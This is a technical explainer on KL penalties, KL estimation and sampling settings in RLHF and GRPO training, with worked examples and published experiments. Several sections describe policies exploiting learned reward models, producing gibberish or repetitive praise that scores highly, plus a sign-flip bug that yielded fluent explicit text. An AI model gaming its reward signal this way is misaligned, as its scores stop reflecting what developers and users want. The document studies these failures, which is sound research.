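# KL penalties, KL estimators and rollout sampling settings as guards against degenerate text in RLHF

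## How reinforcement learning from human feedback can ruin a model's text

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its own output. People compare sample responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. They use this method to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions or writes summaries. Reasoning RL is a similar method that replaces human judgements with a program that checks the model's answers, for example to mathematics problems.

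Both methods can damage a model's text. A model pushed hard enough toward a high score may produce gibberish, repeat one phrase in a loop, or mix languages without being asked to. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this training. How the penalty works, and how it fails, depends on details of the training step that are easy to get wrong.

### One training step

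A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. At each position, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary (50,257 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2). A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, written π.

A step begins with a prompt, and the policy generates one or more responses to it, called rollouts. In the run that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each update used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 responses in all.

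Each rollout then receives a score, called the reward. In RLHF, a reward model assigns it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues built an early reward model at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, then trained a copy of the language model, with a new output layer, to give the chosen continuation the highest score. In reasoning RL, a program compares the final answer with the known correct answer and returns 1 or 0.

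A reward of 0.7 may be good on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one, so the training code subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the policy's usual reward on that prompt. The result is called the advantage. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts answer a question correctly and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. DeepSeek's recipe subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 were right, or all were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

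At the end of the step, the code updates the policy's weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable in their context and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. It applies the penalty for drifting either during this update or earlier, during scoring.

### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes its baseline from a value model, a second network of roughly the policy's size that predicts, from each position in a response, how much reward is still to come. Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so PPO makes several updates on each batch; Ziegler and colleagues made four passes. After the first update, the policy differs slightly from the model that generated the rollouts. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio, which is a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It clips the ratio, commonly to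 between 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving a token's probability further in the favoured direction doesn't improve the objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compared versions of the method on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping to that range gave an average score of 0.82. Using neither clipping nor a penalty gave an average of −0.39, which was negative because of a very low score on one task.

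Clipping discourages large moves away from the model that wrote the current batch, but the policy can still drift far from its starting point over thousands of small updates. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the manual page for an open-source implementation, lists two distances among its training logs, one between consecutive policies and one between the policy and a fixed reference model, and notes that they are different quantities.

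Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, replaces the value model with a simpler baseline, the average reward of a group of responses to the same question, as in the calculation with 16 rollouts above. This saves memory. It also avoids having to predict the reward from a partial response, which is hard because the reward usually arrives only at the last token, and in a long chain of reasoning the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. However, GRPO often samples far more responses per prompt than PPO does, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

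GRPO keeps PPO's clipping formula, which limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, but the clipping may have little effect. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so the ratio stayed at 1. *DeepSeek-R1* allowed a ratio of up to 11 in one training stage, because tighter limits can stop many tokens from contributing to the update.

Two differences between PPO and GRPO matter for text quality. When GRPO scores only the final outcome, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a stray Chinese word in a correct English solution becomes more probable along with the rest of the solution. PPO also usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO usually adds it directly to the loss, which the update minimises. On a mathematics benchmark, DeepSeek found PPO considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting, but nearly as good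 after tuning.

### Probability, entropy and KL divergence

This example uses a vocabulary of five tokens and the unfinished text "The soup was hot". One of the five is the end-of-text token, which stops the response when the program draws it. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen model used for comparison, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning.

| Next token | Policy π | Reference π_ref | log π − log π_ref |
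|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.51 |
| but | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.41 |
| end-of-text | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.29 |
| today | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.41 |
| seventeen | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Training code works with log-probabilities, because the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Natural logarithms give values in nats. The policy's log-probability for "and" is −0.69, and for "seventeen" it is −3.00.

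Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of minus the log-probability, with each token weighted by its own probability:

H(π) = −Σ π(x) log π(x)

For the policy in the table this comes to 1.33 nats. Five equally likely tokens would give 1.61, and complete certainty would give 0.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of the last column, again weighted by the policy's probabilities:

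KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(x) [log π(x) − log π_ref(x)]

The KL divergence here is 0.255 − 0.081 − 0.043 − 0.041 + 0, or about 0.09 nats. The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by a coefficient β.

Three of the five entries in the last column are negative, yet their average, weighted by the policy's own probabilities, is positive. That average is the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A single sample can still give a negative estimate, as "but" does at −0.41. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so training code estimates the divergence from sampled tokens, and it matters a good deal which distribution those tokens came from.

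### What the sampling settings do

The program that draws the tokens can change the policy's probabilities before sampling. The distribution it actually samples from is the sampler, μ, and a handful of settings determine how μ differs from the policy, π.

Temperature divides the model's raw scores by a number T before they become probabilities. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p sampling, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. A minimum length bans the end-of-text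 token until the response reaches that length.

Top-k, top-p and min-p are all forms of truncated sampling, and *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (2024) gives the formula they share. If S is the kept set and π(S) the total probability that the policy gives it, the kept mass, then μ(x) = π(x)/π(S) for tokens in S and zero for the rest. Banning the end-of-text token has the same arithmetic. Applied one at a time to the policy in the table above, the settings give the following, with rounding:

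| Setting | and | but | end-of-text | today | seventeen | Kept mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (T = 1) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Min-p, 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
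| Minimum length not yet reached | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

Top-k with k = 2 also removes the end-of-text token, so the response cannot end at this step even though no one set a minimum length. The min-p value is higher than the 0.05 to 0.1 that Nguyen and colleagues recommend because a five-token vocabulary has very few unlikely tokens to remove.

In a real vocabulary, the three truncation rules give different results when one word has nearly all the probability. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a rainbow in which "light" has a 98.3% probability of being the next word. A temperature of 3 lowers that to 34.4%. Top-p then raises it only to 38.2% and keeps poor candidates such as "a" and "moisture", whereas min-p raises it to 80.9% and keeps only "sunlight" as an alternative.

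These settings may apply even if nobody chose them. Hugging Face's *Generation*, the reference page for the generation function in its Transformers library, gives a default of k = 50 for top-k when nothing else sets it. This default is harmless and probably helpful for someone chatting with a finished model, but in training it can make the KL penalty add to the reward.

### Why a high score does not protect the language

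Language models can produce degenerate text without reinforcement learning. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a story about unicorns in the Andes. When they searched for the most probable continuation, the output kept repeating the name of the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México. When they sampled from the full distribution, the output became incoherent, with lines such as "They say, 'Lunch, marge.'" They attributed the incoherence to the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens together receive too much probability. Loops instead form because each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more probable.

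Reinforcement learning can also degrade text by changing the language a model reasons in. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) documents a more consistent drift, in which reasoning in other languages reverts under GRPO to the language that dominated the model's original training data.

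The reward may not prevent gibberish, even though people dislike it, because the reward model learns from a narrow sample of text. In the basic version of Ziegler and colleagues' method, every continuation that people compared came from the original language model, so nearly all of it was passable English. Such data doesn't determine what score the reward model should give to gibberish. The labels were noisy even for fluent text. Two labellers agreed on the most positive of four continuations 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Optimisation then favours whatever text the reward model overrates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a moving target, because people judged one distribution of responses and the optimised policy produces another. A reward model can therefore predict human choices well on held-out comparisons and still fail on the text that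 the policy later produces.

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* compares the worst cases to adversarial attacks, which are inputs built to fool a classifier. It also mentions milder cases in which the policy overuses exclamation marks or emojis. Ziegler and colleagues saw an extreme case, gibberish that their sentiment classifier rated 99.97% positive.

On this account, moving far from the reference model is dangerous mainly when the reward model overrates unfamiliar text. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) offers some support for this. Two policies trained without a KL penalty both moved far from the reference, but the one trained on an ordinary reward model performed badly, while the one trained on a reward model built to avoid such overestimates performed well. This result is encouraging, though it helps only those who have such a reward model.

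Answer checkers fail differently. A program that compares a number with the known solution is much harder to fool with nonsense, and DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks partly because it had seen policies exploit learned reward models. But the checker looks only at the answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero the reward covered correctness and the placing of reasoning and answer inside the right tags, with no constraint on the reasoning itself. A correct solution in two languages earned exactly what a correct solution in one language did. (The run did include a KL penalty, but with a coefficient of only 0.001 and a reference model that DeepSeek replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps.)

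Anyone setting up such a run therefore has to make several interacting decisions. The first is whether to use a KL penalty at all, and many builders of reasoning models now don't. Those who use one have to choose its strength, β. Published values run from that 0.001 through 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* to a default of 0.05 in Hugging Face's PPO code, but they are hard to compare because the reward scale and the form of the penalty differ. They also have to choose a reference model, which may stay fixed or follow the policy, a formula for estimating the divergence from sampled tokens, and whether to put the estimate in the reward or in the loss. The sampler's probabilities have to match those the training code computes, or the code has to correct for the difference.

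## How the KL penalty keeps text fluent

With the KL penalty in place, training looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here y is a whole response, r(y) is its reward, and E is the average over responses that the policy writes. Both models also condition on the prompt, which these formulas leave out. The coefficient β is the number of points of reward that the objective subtracts for each nat of divergence. If β is 0.1, a change that adds 1 nat of divergence improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1.

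### The best policy under the penalty

This objective has an exact solution. Writing the divergence out as an average gives

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y)]

and taking out a factor of −β gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The quantity π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is nearly a probability distribution over responses, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Call its sum Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

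π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z

The second term doesn't depend on the policy. The first is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy. Ziegler and colleagues stated this result for language models in 2019, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the short proof.

The best policy is therefore the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. Suppose only three responses are possible, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1.

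| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| π* | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

Always giving the top-scoring response earns the most reward, but at this β it is a worse policy than the untrained reference.

The objective pushes a policy toward π*, but real training only approaches it and may stop long before reaching it. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward in one of their tasks by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, their policies were still well short of that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

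### A fluent answer against gibberish

Suppose that the reference model gives a fluent answer a log-probability of −50 and a gibberish answer −200. If each is 50 tokens long, that is an average of −1 per token for the fluent answer and −4 for the gibberish. Under π*, the difference between their log-probabilities is

log π*(gibberish) − log π*(fluent) = −150 + (r(gibberish) − r(fluent)) / β

The fluent text and the gibberish are equally likely when the gibberish scores 150β points higher. The last column of the table below uses a lead of 8 points. A reward error of this size can happen, since the gibberish in Ziegler et al. averaged about +8 on a scale where 0 means the sentiment classifier is undecided.

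| β | Lead at which gibberish is equally likely | Result if gibberish leads by 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 points | Fluent answer about 10³⁰ times likelier |
| 0.01 | 1.5 points | Gibberish likelier by a factor of e⁶⁵⁰ |
| 0 | Any lead at all | Gibberish only |

The shift from fluent text to gibberish is abrupt. At β = 0.1, a reward lead of 14 points leaves gibberish 22,000 times less likely than the fluent answer, and a lead of 16 makes it 22,000 times more likely. Gibberish is therefore still possible under the penalty, which sets how large a reward error must be before the policy favors gibberish. How large that error should have to be depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on β.

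The same arithmetic works for whole classes of strings, which matters because there are vastly more gibberish strings than fluent ones. If every string in a class gets the same reward, the class's total probability under the reference model replaces the single response's probability. The KL penalty therefore still gives strong protection if the reference model rarely writes gibberish of any kind, but little if it often does.

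### The penalty on each token

Because log-probabilities add up along a response, its log-ratio is a sum over positions t:

log π(y) − log π_ref(y) = Σ [log π(y_t | earlier tokens) − log π_ref(y_t | earlier tokens)]

Training code can therefore compute the penalty from two numbers per token, one from each model. In the earlier example, the reference model gave "seventeen" a probability of 0.05 as the next token after "The soup was hot". If the policy raised this to 0.50 and then drew the token, the penalty there would be 2.30 nats, which would subtract 0.23 points of reward at β = 0.1. The per-token penalties also show where in the response the policy departed from the reference, which a single score for the whole response cannot do.

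The penalty combines two separate pressures:

−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β H(π) + β E[log π_ref(y)]

The first term rewards entropy, which keeps the policy from settling on a few responses. The second rewards text that the reference model finds probable. In the five-token example, the entropy is 1.33 nats and the average reference log-probability is −1.42, which add up to −0.09, the negative of the divergence. An experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, described below, indicates that the penalty does more than keep entropy high, because entropy alone does not keep text readable.

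### Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the likelihood of new evidence and rescales the result to give an updated belief, called the posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior over responses, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. Training approximates the posterior by adjusting the policy's weights until its distribution is close to π*, a procedure called variational inference.

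In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then exp(r(y)) is the probability that y is inoffensive, and π* is what the reference model would write given that the text is inoffensive. Other features of its writing change only to the extent that they correlate with offensiveness. Lowering β to 0.1 raises that probability to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had all found the text inoffensive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes a high β as giving a modest update and a low β as coming close to treating the evidence as certain.

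Korbak and colleagues also used this reading to separate two easily confused problems. The first is that reward models can overrate gibberish, as the previous section described. The second, which they called distribution collapse, remains even with a perfect reward model, because the unpenalised optimum puts all its probability on the single best response, or on several if they tie. Better exploration doesn't help, since the collapsed policy is the one that maximises the unpenalised objective.

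Unlike the harm from gibberish, the harm from collapse depends on the task. Someone who wants one translation of a sentence may be happy with the best one every time. Korbak and colleagues conceded that there is a case for this, but reasonably replied that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor anyway.

They also argued that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They pointed out that reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term, whereas some methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution, and are not reinforcement learning, work about as well as the penalised version. This supports their view that minimising the divergence is what matters. Both descriptions lead to the same objective, so choosing between them doesn't change what anyone should compute.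 They acknowledged that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on choosing settings. It also doesn't correct errors in the reward model. If the reward model is confidently wrong about a text, exact Bayesian updating will carry the mistake into the policy.

### Why the direction of the divergence matters

KL divergence is not symmetric. The penalty uses KL(π‖π_ref), usually called the reverse KL, which averages the log-ratio over text from the policy. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over text from the reference model instead. Suppose the reference model writes plain answers, chatty answers and, very occasionally, gibberish.

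| Model | Plain | Chatty | Gibberish | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that has nearly stopped being chatty | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 2.08 |
| Policy that writes gibberish half the time | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 2.76 | 0.69 |

The two directions rank these policies in opposite orders. Reverse KL is large when the policy often writes text to which the reference model assigns low probability, and it has no upper limit. If the reference probability of gibberish fell from 0.001 to e⁻²⁰⁰, the reverse KL of the last policy would rise to about 99 nats, while its forward KL would stay near 0.69. Forward KL would be nearly useless here as a guard against degenerate text, because the reference model almost never writes such text.

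Reverse KL has the opposite weakness. If a policy stops producing half of what the reference model writes and keeps the rest in proportion, the KL is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. Keeping only 1% gives a KL of 4.6 nats, which lowers the reward by less than half a point at β = 0.1. Collapsing to a single response gives a much larger KL, 50 nats for the fluent answer in the earlier example. So the penalty resists total collapse, but a policy can stay fluent while becoming much less varied than the reference model.

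Reverse KL is also the practical choice because it is an average over the policy's own text, which the rollouts already supply. Forward KL would need samples from the reference model. As Korbak and colleagues noted, ordinary supervised training does use the forward direction, with human-written text in place of the reference model's. That objective severely penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something a person wrote, so it encourages broad coverage.

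### The first experiments

The method is older than RLHF for large language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to melodies in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to teach it rules of composition, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. A frozen copy of the original network served as the reference. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% before reinforcement learning to almost zero after it.

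A comparison model trained on the rules alone produced notes with an average log-probability of −3.65 under the original network. There were 38 possible choices at each step, and the logarithm of 1/38 is −3.64, so by that measure the model's output was no closer to the songs than random notes. The versions tied to the original network kept higher log-probabilities through three million training steps.

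In a study with 192 ratings, listeners clearly preferred these versions to the original network. This result supports the whole method more than the penalty itself, because the listeners did not hear the model trained on rules alone. One of the preferred versions had no entropy term in its objective and only added the reference log-probability to the reward. Listeners did not rate it significantly differently from the best version with the full penalty.

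Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to GPT-2. In their sentiment task, the model read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more. They asked labellers to judge only how positive a continuation was and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic, so the penalty was part of the task's definition. Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the original in 88% of contexts.

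Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model without the penalty, using the sentiment classifier as the reward. Given three unrelated story openings, it produced practically the same line each time: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". This output shows both problems that Korbak and colleagues distinguish, gibberish and collapse. Ziegler and colleagues then replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The output became more varied but was still gibberish, with phrases like "Love this ride instantly tightly". Both models reached the same very high average score. These are a handful of printed samples, not a measured comparison, but the failure is so complete that more samples would hardly change the conclusion that the entropy bonus did not keep the text fluent without the KL penalty.

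### The sign-flip bug

In the same project, a code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues noted that a reversed reward normally leads to nonsense. Here, however, the bug had reversed the KL penalty too, so the model kept writing natural language while seeking the lowest human ratings.

Their account makes sense if one sign flip applied to the whole penalised reward, r − β KL, and the other to the penalty alone. The second flip would have undone the first for the penalty, leaving −r − β KL. Reversing both terms only once would have given −r + β KL, which rewards the policy for leaving the reference model and ought to produce nonsense.

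The optimum of that objective is π_ref(y) exp(−r(y)/β), which stays fluent but favours text with low reward r(y). Because the instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, even from innocuous prompts. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. The penalty kept the output close to natural language, as intended, but it did not stop the model from writing fluent text that nobody wanted.

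### From summaries to general instructions

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the penalty with larger models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, that summarised Reddit posts. Their reference was a model they had already trained on human-written summaries, and β was 0.05. They wanted the penalty to act as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained without reinforcement learning.

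They also varied β while training against an earlier reward model. As the policies moved away from the reference, people at first liked the summaries better. Then the ratings fell, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences. One policy had reached a divergence of 250 nats, or about 5 nats per token for a summary of 48 tokens. A typical summary from it began "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Stiennon and colleagues observed that such summaries still gave the rough gist of the post. Text can evidently become very ugly before it becomes meaningless. (Whether a stronger penalty does more than stopping the run sooner is a separate matter, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that in its setting it did not.)

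OpenAI then moved from single tasks to general written instructions with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained by RLHF and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labellers found its outputs more appropriate than GPT-3's and more reliable at following explicit constraints. InstructGPT did much to make the recipe standard, but comparing it with GPT-3 tests the whole recipe and cannot show how much the KL penalty contributed.

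### Training with and without the penalty

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. They trained a small GPT-2 model to continue film reviews positively, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. In some runs they adjusted β to hold the divergence near a target, and in others they used no penalty. They repeated each run with five random seeds, and three people rated each of 100 continuations per model.

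Naturalness is measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Lower values mean more predictable text. The figures below are for PPO. For runs with a penalty, the classifier and perplexity figures come from the loosest target.

| Text | Classifier sentiment | Perplexity | Human sentiment rating | Human coherence rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.49 | 32.2 | 3.10 | 3.60 |
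| PPO with penalty | 0.60 | 33.8 | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| PPO without penalty | 0.84 | 41.9 | 4.36 | 3.16 |
| Human-written reviews | n/a | n/a | 3.01 | 4.13 |

Removing the penalty more than tripled the gain in classifier sentiment but reduced naturalness on both measures. The text also became less varied. Before training, about 47,600 word pairs appeared only once in the output. Training reduced that number to 45,200 with the penalty and 31,200 without it. The unpenalised model learned to write praise whatever the review was about, and one sample repeats "I highly recommend these movies!"

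The perplexity result is weaker evidence than it looks because GPT-2 was both the reference model and the model used to measure perplexity. A penalty for diverging from GPT-2 would be expected to improve the score almost automatically. The human ratings, which avoid this problem, show a 0.30-point drop in coherence. The drop is statistically significant (p = 0.035) but not large, and the raters agreed only weakly. People also noticed the extra positivity, so the increase in reward partly reflected a real change in the text.

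None of these samples is as bad as the gibberish Ziegler and colleagues reported. The length of training may explain the difference, since training here lasted 64,000 steps, while theirs used two million continuations. Dropping the penalty may therefore seem worthwhile in a short run but degrade the text in a long one.

The penalty was also not enough by itself. Ramamurthy and colleagues normally discounted later rewards slightly, which reduces the credit that the first tokens of a response receive from the final score. When they removed the discount but kept the penalty, perplexity rose to 41.0, almost as high as with no penalty at all, and the classifier's sentiment score was only 0.65. They also used top-k sampling with k = 50 and a minimum length of 48 tokens, both of which can distort the estimated divergence, so their KL targets are a poor guide for other runs.

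The reference model made the largest difference on two other tasks, writing a sentence that uses a given set of words and describing the data in a table. The pretrained model, T5, was bad at both, so penalizing the policy for moving away from it pushed the policy towards nonsense, such as repeating parts of the input. Ramamurthy and colleagues largely fixed this by first training T5 on human-written examples and using the result as both the starting point and the reference. The formula for π* predicts this, because making good answers likely when the reference model rarely writes them requires very large rewards or a very small β.

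## Setting the penalty's strength, and what it cannot prevent

Some teams keep β fixed for the whole run. Others set a target KL divergence and use a small controller to adjust β to reach it.

### A fixed coefficient or a target divergence

A fixed β keeps the objective the same from start to finish, but it is hard to predict how far the policy will move. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore updated β as training went on:

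error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 8 nats, as in one of their experiments, and β starts at 0.05. If the first batch has a KL of 12 nats, the raw error is 0.5, the limit reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2% to 0.0510. If the next batch has a KL of 9 nats, the error is 0.125 and β rises by another 1.25% to 0.0516. β keeps rising until the KL reaches the target, even though the KL is already falling.

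No update can raise β by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. This limit stops one odd batch from upsetting training, and although it makes β slow to change, a run of two million continuations in batches of 1,024 has about 2,000 batches, which is enough for β to adjust. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, uses a more complex controller that also responds to how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing. The controller targets a KL of 0.15 nats per token, within a band of 0.10 to 0.20, and reportedly settles faster and overshoots less than the simple rule.

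A controller is most useful when nobody knows the size of the reward in advance. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sets a student model's reward to the change that reinforcement learning made to a teacher's log-probabilities. The size of that change depends on the teacher's own reward and β, which nobody can recover from the teacher's weights, so no single coefficient suits every pair of models. The method adjusts the student's coefficient during training, using the sign of the reward instead of a KL target.

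Controllers that aim at a KL target need an accurate KL measurement. Truncated sampling can make the measured KL negative. While it stays negative, Ziegler and colleagues' rule cuts β by 2% at every update, halving it in about 35 updates, just when the policy may need more restraint. If the reward's scale is known, a fixed β is a reasonable default, as long as someone monitors the KL.

### Published coefficients

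Stiennon and colleagues' value of 0.05 has become a convention for summarising Reddit posts. *REBEL* (2024) uses it for PPO and two simpler methods on that task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, compared several values using human ratings. Coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were about 0.01 to 0.02. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) chose 0.02 and 0.03 after a small search.

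KL coefficients vary much more in reasoning RL. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tried values from 0.05 to 1 on mathematics problems. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) used 0.0001 to train a small NVIDIA model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

| Source | Training | β | Nats of KL that cost one point of reward |
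|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | RLHF, summaries | 0.05 | 20 |
| *REBEL* | RLHF, summaries | 0.05 | 20 |
| *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* | RLHF | 0.02 and 0.03 | 50 and 33 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | RLHF, instructions | 0.01–0.02 | 50–100 |
| Shah and colleagues | Reasoning RL | 0.05–1 | 1–20 |
| *DeepSeekMath* | Reasoning RL | 0.04 | 25 |
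| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | Reasoning RL | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Reasoning RL | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

These numbers are not directly comparable, partly because the scale of the reward differs between runs. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by ten. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that its scores on the reference model's text had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Stiennon and colleagues only shifted theirs so that human-written summaries scored 0 on average, which left the scale unchanged.

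If an answer checker returns only 0 or 1, no policy can gain more than 1 point over the reference, so at β = 0.05 any policy more than 20 nats from the reference scores lower than the reference once the penalty is subtracted. Spread over the 1,024 tokens that Shah and colleagues allowed, this limit is about 0.02 nats per token. At β = 0.0001 the limit is 10,000 nats, or more than 1 nat per token for responses of 8,000 tokens, which rules out very little. Liu and colleagues still found that entropy fell more slowly with this penalty than with none.

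Total drift also depends on response length. An average drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 0.24 nats over the 24 tokens in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment task, and to 80 nats over 8,000 tokens of reasoning.

Some code also averages the penalty over the tokens in the response. If it subtracts this average from a reward that isn't divided by length, a β of 0.05 on a 200-token response has the same effect as a β of 0.00025 on the summed penalty. Averaging doesn't weaken the penalty relative to the reward if the code also divides the reward term by the length. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, averages both terms.

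In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards rescales the reward but not a KL penalty in the loss. When 8 of 16 answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the weight of the reward. When only 1 is right, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the weight roughly quadruples. The same β is therefore a weaker penalty, relative to the reward, on questions the policy nearly always gets right or wrong than on those in between.

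Even with all of this matched, the best β depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that lowering β caused large drops in overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model but improved performance with a 70-billion-parameter one. Scores on one benchmark, AlpacaEval, were highest at the lowest β tested, probably because GPT-4 supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and also judged the benchmark. A search over β therefore needs a judge that doesn't share the reward model's biases, and someone should also read samples.

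### When the reference model goes stale

The penalty applies to useful changes as well as harmful ones. A policy that has improved over thousands of updates may be many nats from its reference, and each further gain in reward has to outweigh the penalty for moving further away. Eventually the gain and the penalty balance, and learning stops. Liu and colleagues saw the KL term increasingly dominate the loss while the policy's updates shrank.

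Their remedy was a reset, which they did when validation scores fell or stopped improving. They copied the current policy into the reference model, which brings the measured KL back to zero, and cleared the optimiser's stored state. When they extended the first stage of training without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply, and a reset restored progress. Because they changed the reference and the optimiser together, this comparison can't show which change helped.

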